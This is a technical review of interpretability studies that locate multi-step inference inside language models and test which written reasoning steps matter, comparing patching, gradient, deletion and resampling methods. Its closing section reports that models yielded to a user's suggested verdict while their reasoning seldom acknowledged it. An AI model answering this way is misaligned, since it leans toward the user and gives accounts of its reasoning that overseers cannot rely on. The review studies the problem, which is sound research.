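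Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, made an early attempt to locate both steps in ordinary pretrained models. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model also answered correctly without the source entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared the questions each model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately.

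They read the model's states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a different prompt and has the model describe it. This prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. If the model writes about John Lennon after receiving a state from "Imagine", that state counts as encoding the bridge entity. Each entry in the middle columns below gives the share of correctly answered questions where the bridge entity was decoded this way and the average layer where it was first decoded.

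| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, at the source entity's last token | Answer, at the prompt's last token | Failures repaired by back-patching, at each of these tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 41%, 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 32%, 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 39%, 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 57%, 58% |
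| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 66%, 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 63%, 62% |

Biran and colleagues concluded that the model works out "John Lennon" at "Imagine" in the early layers, moves this information to the final "is" in the middle layers, and works out "Yoko Ono" there in later layers. They tested for this transfer by blocking attention from the last token to the source entity in windows of seven layers, and also used two methods of reading hidden states. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, so the figure doesn't show how often blocking attention alone changed the answer.

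The layer numbers are approximate. Patchscopes lets the model keep computing after the copy, so a state that contains only "Imagine" and "performer" might become "John Lennon" during the second run. The method also had many chances to succeed, with three samples for every layer of the second prompt, or 96 attempts per state in a 32-layer model.

In three of the six models, the answer also appeared at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did. In LLaMA 3 70B, the average was layer 30.7 for the answer and 35.2 for the bridge entity. The averages cover different sets of questions, but they don't fit well with the idea that "John Lennon" always reaches the last token before the model computes "Yoko Ono" there.

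Biran and colleagues suggested that failures happen because the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. They tested this with back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that the model can use the early layers again. Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of failures.

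That rate counts a failure as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. It shows that a repair often exists, but Biran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would know in advance which combination to use. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In four models, the bridge entity became readable later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it became readable earlier.

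### Does the bridge entity always come first?

Later studies found that both the position and the order can vary. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state. In the model it examined, the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the first relation's position rather than the source entity's. This makes sense if the relation comes after the source entity, because the model can't identify the bridge entity before it has read both.

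Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) posed a larger challenge in *Layer-Order Inversion*, where they applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, their results agree with the earlier ordering. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at the source entity around layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 10.1. On four-step questions, however, the final answer appeared at the last token around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity appeared at the source entity, around layer 5.6. The model cannot have derived the answer from a bridge entity it had not yet computed.

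Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including the answer, and that later attention layers select among them. This seems plausible, but Patchscopes gives noisy results on states from early layers, and GPT-J doesn't show the same clear reversal. For four-step questions, GPT-J's average layer was 9.5 for the final answer and 5.4 for the first bridge entity, based on only 42 correct answers.

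Even on two-step questions, the answer was often readable at the source entity's position. In GPT-J, it first appeared there around layer 3.8, slightly before the bridge entity, which appeared around layer 4.4. A two-stage account in which that position holds only the bridge entity is therefore too simple.

Liu and colleagues also tested the states causally by copying activations from a run with a noised subject into the clean run. In GPT-J, changing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than changing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, changes at the last tokens had much weaker effects. Which position matters may therefore depend as much on the model as on the question.

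### A readable middle answer that may not be used

Arithmetic makes it easier to separate what a state contains from what the model uses, because the researcher knows every intermediate value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that produces six vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written reasoning. This takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, but the middle answer still never appears as text. The model receives three numbers and has to compute

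s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the middle value s₂ is 13 and the answer s₃ is 16.

The logit lens decoded s₂ at all six latent steps, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and restored one state at a time from the correct run. Restoring the state after the second layer at the marker that opens the latent thoughts recovered 100% of the answers. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80%, and the second about 70%. Restoring any of the last steps recovered none, although s₂ was readable there.

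The model may still use some of the later steps. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's attention to every latent position except one, any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy, probably because several steps hold copies of s₂. Restoring only the fourth copy leaves the wrong value in the earlier ones, which may then determine the answer. Restoring the opening marker is more effective because the model computes all the latent steps after it. The fifth and sixth steps failed both tests, so they are the best examples of steps where the middle value is readable but apparently not needed.

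Restoring latent steps never undid the effect of changing the third input, x₃, but restoring the answer position after the second layer always did. Evidently, x₃ does not pass through the latent steps, and the model combines it with s₂ at the answer position.

### How an attribution graph represents the Texas step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used gradients to propose a middle step and interventions to test it. Their attribution graph shows how internal features influence one another. Features are learned units that often correspond to concepts such as "Texas".

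Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build the graph:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using features of which only a few are active at a time. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Replace its feed-forward blocks with the features, and add an error term wherever the features don't reproduce the original activations exactly.
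3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values on this prompt.
4. Compute the influence of every active feature on later features and on the output, and remove the weak connections.

With these quantities frozen, a feature's input before its activation function is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph:

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛ × w(s → t)

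Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w(s → t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to aₛ when the model's nonlinear parts are frozen. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and a "capital" feature has activation 3 and weight 1, they contribute 2 and 3 to a "say Austin" feature. These scores are gradient times activation, but they add up exactly because the frozen model is linear between features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation because large changes can affect it differently from the original model.

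In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand before testing the graph in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

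They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with an Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on this prompt, despite the shortcut. Swaps with places that were not US states sometimes needed larger changes to the activations, which suggests those features fitted less naturally into the computation.

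The test is better evidence of what the middle step represents than of its exact layer, because each group can combine several features. It is also partly circular for internal effects, because it holds activations before a chosen layer at values that guarantee agreement with the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the output. They say they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

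### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph tracks the information that attention moves between positions, but not why the model attends to those positions. In the IOI sentence, the second "John" matters largely because it steers later heads' attention away from John and towards Mary. If those attention weights are frozen, the graph can show the name being copied from "Mary" while assigning little importance to the second "John". Patching the second "John" would change the attention weights and reveal that token's effect.

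*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, for a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original graph connected "Sally" to the output but did not explain how the model found that name.

Their solution breaks up the score that a head computes before softmax:

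attention score = (state at the reading position)ᵀ × W × (state at the position being read)

W is a matrix of fixed weights for that head. Each state is approximately a sum of features, so multiplying out the expression gives one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads matched features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally" that mark the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those name features from the relevant heads' attention calculation, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

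They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that these heads normally compensate. Their method also doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because a position can gain weight when the scores of other positions fall.

### Moving a query from a later pass

The second step of an inference can be choosing where to attend. Suppose a prompt includes the facts that Bob has box D and that box D contains blue, followed by a question about the colour in Bob's box. Once the model has identified box D as Bob's, it has to attend to the sentence about that box's contents.

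Many models can't reliably make a two-step inference without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used two-step questions about three people's birth years to test models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. None reliably beat the guessing rate of 33.3%. Researchers should therefore check that a model can make the inference before studying where it happens.

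In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the Ouro models, which run the same stack of layers four times before producing a token. After one pass, the model with 1.4 billion parameters correctly answered 58.3% of questions like the one about Bob, and the model with 2.6 billion answered 65.3%, where guessing gives 25%. After three passes, they reached 93.8% and 99.5%. Accuracy on one-step questions was already close to 100% after the first pass, so most of the gain came from combining the facts.

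Mu and Wang took the queries at the last token from the third pass and put them into the same layers and heads in the first pass. Queries determine which tokens a head attends to. They left the information at all earlier tokens unchanged. They tested questions that the model had answered wrongly after one pass and correctly after three. The swap corrected the answers to 89.8% of these in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger one. Queries from another question corrected only 23.7% and 20.6%, about as many as guessing would.

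This test is stricter than back-patching because Mu and Wang fixed the intervention before the experiment instead of searching for the best pair of layers for each question. In contrast, moving the later keys and values of the two relevant facts repaired only 26.2% and 33.2%. Attention searches the keys and copies the values, so the first pass seems to have stored much of the necessary information but used the wrong queries to retrieve it.

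Mu and Wang also used a donor question to separate the bridge entity from the answer. Bob's box and the contents of the boxes differed between the donor and recipient questions. If the donor query carried "look in box C", the model should return the colour in the recipient's box C. It did so in 45.0% and 48.0% of cases, and returned the donor's own answer in 13.3% and 8.2%.

The larger model also followed the line position of the donor's answer in 34.8% of cases, so the query doesn't always carry the box's identity. The repair is weaker on natural questions and appears only in the larger model. The experiment moves queries at all layers, so it identifies where the model uses the result of the first step, but not where it computes that result.

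### Does self-influence trace a reasoning path?

Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, proposed a different gradient-based way to follow reasoning through the layers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 IOI sentences, found circuits with EAP and EAP-IG, and gave every token a score in each layer of the circuit:

I(x, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the circuit's weights in that layer, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to those weights. The formula comes from influence functions, which estimate how counting one training example more heavily would change the loss on another. Self-influence uses the same example for both. For a single weight with a gradient of 3 and a second derivative of 2, the score is −3 × ½ × 3 = −4.5. The published scores are positive, so they presumably omit the minus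 sign.

Self-influence measures how strongly the loss on an example responds to training on that example. Saliency and patching instead hold the weights fixed and change the input or an activation. A token could have a large self-influence because the model would learn a lot from it, even if it currently contributes little to the answer.

For the prompt "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", Zhang and colleagues describe a path that resembles human reasoning. They say the early layers identify the two names, the middle layers interpret "gave" and mark Amy as the giver, and the final layers infer the recipient.

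Their scores support only part of this. "Christina" scores highest in the first layer, at 1.834 for the EAP circuit. But "went" and "to" both score higher than "gave" in four of the five layers indexed 4 to 8. In the last layer, "Christina" and "Amy" have the lowest scores, both 0.43, and "went" has the highest, 0.50. The score for "Amy" is up from 0.25 in the previous layer, but every other token's score also rises.

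The two mentions of "Amy" also have identical scores in all twelve layers. Patching a sentence of this kind shows the decisive difference moving from the second mention of the repeated name to the final "to" around layers 7 and 8. Scores that don't distinguish the two mentions can't identify that path. The published scores for this sentence also stop at "gave", before the final "to" where the model predicts the recipient.

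Zhang and colleagues used interventions to test their circuits, but not their claims about tokens. EAP-IG circuits restored more than 80% of the model's performance with about 800 edges, while EAP circuits stayed below 60%. These tests show how well the selected connections work together, but not that "gave" is important in the middle layers. A researcher could test that by replacing the middle-layer state at "gave" with the state at a verb that reverses the roles, such as "received", in another sentence, and measuring how the prediction changes.

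### Circuits for choosing a premise and a rule

Patching can also locate the parts of a longer deduction. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave four language models lists of facts and rules, with worked examples of how to apply them. The models wrote short symbolic steps, such as using fact A and rule 4 to derive D. The researchers analysed the individual forward passes that determine the next premise, whether to add another, and which rule to use. Most of the tokens to which the models gave less than 80% probability came from these choices.

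For each decision, the experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in a relevant fact, rule or set of examples, and denoised one attention head at a time. Patching a head at the changed fact or rule identified heads that read the information, while patching at the token just before the decision identified heads that use it to make the decision.

In all four models, reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than decision heads. Among the decision heads, those that matched rule conditions were in the earliest layers, followed by heads that carried out the search strategy from the examples and heads that selected premises and rules. Rule selection depended on few heads. Restoring a single head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

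Path patching then tested how one head affects another:

1. Run the clean prompt, but give an early head its activation from the corrupted prompt.
2. Record how this changes the activation of a later head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, changing only the later head to the recorded activation.
4. Measure the change in the probability of the correct token.

In Llama, for example, two of the strongest effects for matching rule conditions were on head 12 in layer 19, one from head 12 in layer 11 and the other from head 3 in layer 12. These effects are better evidence that the heads work in sequence than the order of the layers alone. However, other components can carry the early head's influence to the later one during the first run, so a strong effect doesn't prove a direct connection.

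Nguyen and colleagues also set the outputs of the selected heads to zero at every token. Removing these heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps almost to zero in all four models, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it far less. On two existing logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% and 29.2%, close to chance for two and three possible answers respectively. The models still wrote in the right format but made wrong deductions.

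These heads clearly matter for deduction, but they don't seem to be specific to it. Removing them together also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, much more than removing random heads did. The study didn't patch the feed-forward blocks, so it may have missed other parts of the computation.

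## Which written reasoning steps matter, and do gradients find them?

When a model writes out its reasoning, an intermediate result such as "Texas" can appear in the text rather than only in the model's activations. A written step can influence the answer directly or by changing later steps.

Gradients don't capture how a reasoning step influences which tokens the model writes later. The model chooses each token by sampling from its predicted probabilities or taking the most likely token. A tiny change to an earlier embedding shifts the probabilities slightly but almost always leaves the chosen token the same, so the gradient of the choice is zero. Researchers therefore hold the written text fixed, run the model over it once, and compute gradients as they would for any other prompt. The resulting scores don't account for other text the model might have written.

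### Four tests of one short chain

Suppose a model has to find the price of a 40-dollar coat after a 50% discount and a further 10% discount. It writes four steps and then answers "18":

- A: The second discount applies to the reduced price.
- B: Half of 40 is 20.
- C: 10% of 20 is 2.
- D: 20 − 2 = 18.

We assume that the model copies the answer if the text already contains it, and can do one small calculation, but not two, without writing it down.

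| Test | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Keeps the text and measures the slope of the answer's logit with respect to each step's embeddings | D ranks first, because the model copies "18" from it |
| Deletion | Removes a step and keeps the later ones | No single step matters, since without D the model can subtract 2 from 20 itself |
| Resampling | Stops before a step and lets the model write a new one and everything after it | A ranks first, because the model might write "The discounts add up to 60%" and arrive at 16 |
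| Patching | Keeps the text but takes a step's hidden states from a matching solution for a 60-dollar coat, which ends in 27 | D ranks first in early layers, but no step matters in late layers, when "18" has already reached the answer position |

If the researcher first removes D because it states the answer, C becomes the only step the model needs, since it contains both numbers for the subtraction. A and B are still unnecessary.

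All four results are correct. Deletion is the right test for shortening the text, and resampling is the right one for finding where the model could have gone wrong. A gradient score is useful for either purpose only if it predicts the results of the corresponding test.

### Deleting steps in order of their gradients

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used gradients to decide which reasoning steps to delete first. They tested five reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only problems that a model solved with its written reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it.

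A step was roughly a sentence. Nikankin and colleagues removed every step that was enough to give the answer on its own, like D, and cut the text off at the first point where the model could already answer correctly. On HARP, this left between 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model. They then computed the influence of each remaining step i on each later step j:

influence of i on j = ‖gradient of (sum of the probabilities of the tokens in j) with respect to the embeddings of i‖

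Starting from the last step, they traced the strongest influences backwards and dropped the steps that this search didn't reach. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, beginning with those that had the lowest average influence. They accepted a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five samples and still assigned the shortened text a reasonably high probability.

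For comparison, they deleted steps in random order and in an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that read the text. The table shows the steps left at the end as a percentage of those in the shortened text, not of everything the model wrote. Lower is better.

| Model | HARP: gradient | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: gradient | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
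| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The gradient order beat the random order in nine of ten cases, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and lost by 2.2 points for OLMo-3 on HARP. Gradients therefore contain a little information about which steps the model needs. Most of the shortening comes from testing the deletions, since even a random order removes about two thirds or more of the steps. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the random version skipped the backward search and considered every step for deletion.

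The choice of metric may have disadvantaged the gradients. Much of a written solution consists of highly predictable tokens whose probabilities are already close to 1, so a step's influence on them will look small.

More elaborate gradient methods made little difference. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the plain gradient left 27.8% of the steps, gradient times input 29.2%, and integrated gradients (IG) 26.1%. IG used five points and the average embedding of the tokens in the text as its baseline. The percentages varied by about 14 points between problems, so with 121 problems each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to rank the three methods with confidence. Nikankin and colleagues chose the plain gradient because IG takes much more computation.

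Gemini's order was worse than random in all ten cases. Evidently, the model can often do without steps that look essential to a reader.

### Redundant steps and what activations reveal about them

Deleting a single step while keeping the others rarely affected the answer. Nikankin and colleagues also tried replacing a step with filler text, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with averages from other contexts, but these rarely affected the answer either. They attribute this to redundancy, as in the coat example, where D repeats the results of B and C. This makes it hard to test gradients against single deletions on a long solution, because most measured effects are close to zero.

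They then trained small classifiers to predict from a step's activations whether the step was important or removable. The classifiers were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while Gemini reached at most 60% even with the full text. Activations at a step cannot depend on later text, so they contain information about the step's importance before the model has used that step.

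The labels for these classifiers came partly from gradients, which could have made the result circular. But when the labels came from random-order deletion, accuracy was still between 75% and 83%. Classifiers trained on the activations of a different model given the same text did about as well. This suggests that the classifiers detect something about the text that many models represent, and not necessarily how one model uses its own reasoning.

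### Gradients as predictors of ablation

In a more direct test, gradients did worse than a method based on attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, had a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer reading-comprehension questions and questions about global opinions. They scored each sentence or token of its reasoning, and of the passage if there was one, by its influence on the final response. For the gradient baseline, they took the L1 norm of the gradient of the response's log-probability and summed it over the tokens of each sentence.

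They tested the scores in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring items and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Second, they removed random sets of items and computed the rank correlation between the response's actual probability and the sum of the remaining items' scores. Their own method, AT2, consistently outperformed the gradient on these tests.

AT2 scores a sentence by the attention it receives, with a different weight for each attention head. It learns the weights from 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each response.

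This is good evidence against using gradient norms to find the steps that matter, but weaker evidence against gradients in general. Norms have no sign, which puts them at a disadvantage in the second test. AT2 was also trained on the kind of intervention that the tests used. A comparison with gradient times input or IG, whose scores are signed, would be fairer.

### Integrated gradients and indirect influence

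In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) prefer integrated gradients to deletion because deletion can underrate steps that help indirectly. For example, a passage that works out what the problem is asking may be essential at first, but removing it changes little if the later steps remain. They raise the same objection to forcing the model to answer after each step, because an early step may not immediately make the right answer more likely.

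IG can capture part of this indirect influence. When the model processes step C, its hidden states depend on step B, and the gradient includes that route. But IG holds the text fixed, so in the coat example it cannot credit step A for leading the model to write B instead of a calculation with 60%. Wang and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to expect IG to differ from deletion, but IG cannot replace resampling.

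They divided each solution into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and computed two numbers for each segment of N tokens:

strength = (sum of the absolute IG scores) / √N

consistency = |sum of the IG scores| / (sum of the absolute IG scores)

If four tokens score 3, −1, 2 and 0, the strength is 6/2 = 3 and the consistency is 4/6, or about 0.67. In solutions by a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for about 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues count a segment as important if it has high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8. They think segments where nearly all the scores have the same sign are often superficial, such as those that explain an answer the model has already found.

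To check this, they forced the model to answer before and after each segment, sampling 32 answers each time. The share of correct answers rose more after important segments than after the others. This supports the scores, although it relies on one of the measures that Wang and colleagues had criticised. They also trained models on only the important segments. Compared with training on the full text, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18%. That is useful in practice, but a segment can be good training material even if the model that wrote it didn't rely on it.

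### Letting the model write something else

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the influence that gradients leave out. They collected one right and one wrong solution from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place.

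Often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and then the comparison is uninformative. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations that began with a different meaning, as measured by a model that compares sentences:

importance of a sentence = KL(final answers after a different sentence ‖ final answers after the original sentence)

This number can be very noisy when the model almost always writes the same thing, because fewer than ten continuations may be left to compare. Calculating it also takes a lot of compute, since an average-length solution requires about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

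Sentences that state a plan or express doubt had more influence than sentences that calculate or recall a fact. The result was similar for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model before and after each sentence and forced an answer, the calculations had the largest effect. In the coat example, A similarly determines which calculation the model does, and the later steps produce the number.

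In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answers did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done any of the calculations the new plan required.

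Resampling can also show how one sentence leads to another. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would next propose going through each step again. A gradient computed on the finished text could show that the second sentence's tokens are sensitive to the first sentence, but not how often the model would have written the second sentence without the first.

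### Attention to important sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of which sentences are important. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, and these are mostly the same sentences for different receiver heads. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues found that removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing other heads from the same layers, but only when they removed a great many. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when they were receiver heads and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads. When 256 heads were removed, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than average, but this doesn't show that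 their attention identifies the decisive sentences.

As a causal test, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the effects found by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention from receiver heads had a correlation of 0.22 with the resampling effects.

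Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since the measures cover partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlations for the blocking test were positive in 19 of 20 solutions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking explains only about 4% of the variance in the other. Someone who chose sentences to study by their attention scores would miss many that resampling identifies. Sentence position also affects the attention scores, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

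### Deletion with the later text held fixed

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between causes within one text and causes of the distribution of texts that a model might write. Its method, AttriCoT, measures causes within one text. It deletes one sentence of the prompt or the reasoning, runs the model over the rest, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later step. A single forward pass measures a sentence's effect on all later steps, so a text with 150 sentences takes about 150 passes, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

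AttriCoT then fits a linear model in which each sentence is either present or absent:

log-probability of step t ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the earlier sentences that are present

With one deletion at a time and no penalty on large scores, this linear fit is exact, and a sentence's score is the drop in log-probability when that sentence is deleted. Wei and colleagues also deleted random pairs of sentences, which doubled the computation but improved the results only slightly. A linear model still cannot represent redundancy, because it assumes that the effect of deleting several sentences is the sum of their separate effects.

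Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences together, up to 20% of those before a step, and measuring how much the step's log-probability fell. They compared AttriCoT with Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method on four models and five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of attention blocking. On logic puzzles, the two methods were almost equal, with attention blocking slightly ahead for one model. Asking language models to rank the sentences worked much worse.

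AttriCoT has an advantage because it computes its scores by deleting sentences, as the evaluation does. It predicts well how deletions affect a fixed text, but this does not make it better at finding sentences where the model could have taken a different course. Wei and colleagues did not include a gradient method in the comparison. AttriCoT would be a good standard for testing one because both hold the later text fixed, so any differences would come only from the size and kind of change.

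### Replacing the hidden states of the whole reasoning text

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought. In the first run, they replaced the hidden states at all the reasoning tokens in one layer with states from the second run, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning:

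score = (drop from reasoning positions − drop from random positions) / (sum of the two drops)

If the drops are 3 and 1, the score is 0.5. Negative scores count as zero, and so do cases where both drops are too small to measure reliably. The control accounts for the general damage any such patch may do.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the scores of 11 models were mostly low. The highest average over all layers was 0.123, for a small Phi model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, while Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, scored 0.0065. The effects were often confined to a few layers. Among school mathematics problems, those that needed longer calculations tended to have higher scores.

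A model can use its reasoning and still get a low score. Attention may already have moved the result to the answer position, in which case patching the reasoning tokens has no effect, as the last row of the table for the coat example shows. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero only rules out further influence from those positions at that layer.

This explanation works less well for Qwen3-4B, which had an average score of 0.0000 in every layer, including the first, where attention has had little opportunity to move a whole chain of thought's contents elsewhere. The model may not have needed its reasoning to answer these questions, or the control patches may have done as much damage as the others. The individual drops would distinguish these cases, but they can't be recovered from the combined score. The layer-by-layer comparisons between models also use only 20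 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

### Moving reasoning states into a run without reasoning

The reverse experiment tests whether states from a chain of thought are enough to improve an answer that the model gives directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using simple arithmetic word problems. For each attention head and each reasoning token, they took the head's output at that token and inserted it into the same head in a run without reasoning, at the position right after "The answer is".

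Patching one head at a time did not move the prediction meaningfully towards the one the model makes after reasoning. Dura and colleagues then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, chose the most influential heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. This moved the prediction, but patching random activations into the same heads did not.

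Activations from the reasoning about a different problem also had some effect, but less. The patched heads therefore seem to carry both information about the specific problem and something general about answering after a chain of thought, such as where to put a number. It is also unclear how much we can learn from the experiment about the tokens that supplied the activations. In a normal run, a head's output at a noun in the reasoning stays at that noun's position, and later layers have to read it from there. Dura and colleagues inserted it directly at the answer position, where the model would not ordinarily receive it in that form.

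### Information at line breaks and indents

The states that matter in a reasoning text may also be at tokens that mean almost nothing. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues found such a case by combining IG, ablation and activation patching. They asked two models whether an anecdote's author had behaved wrongly, and in some prompts they added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

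This suggestion lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, from 76.2% to 72.6%, and that of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search followed by manual checks found explicit acknowledgements of the suggestion in 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses, though it may have missed some. Reading the reasoning would therefore often not reveal that the suggestion had affected the answer.

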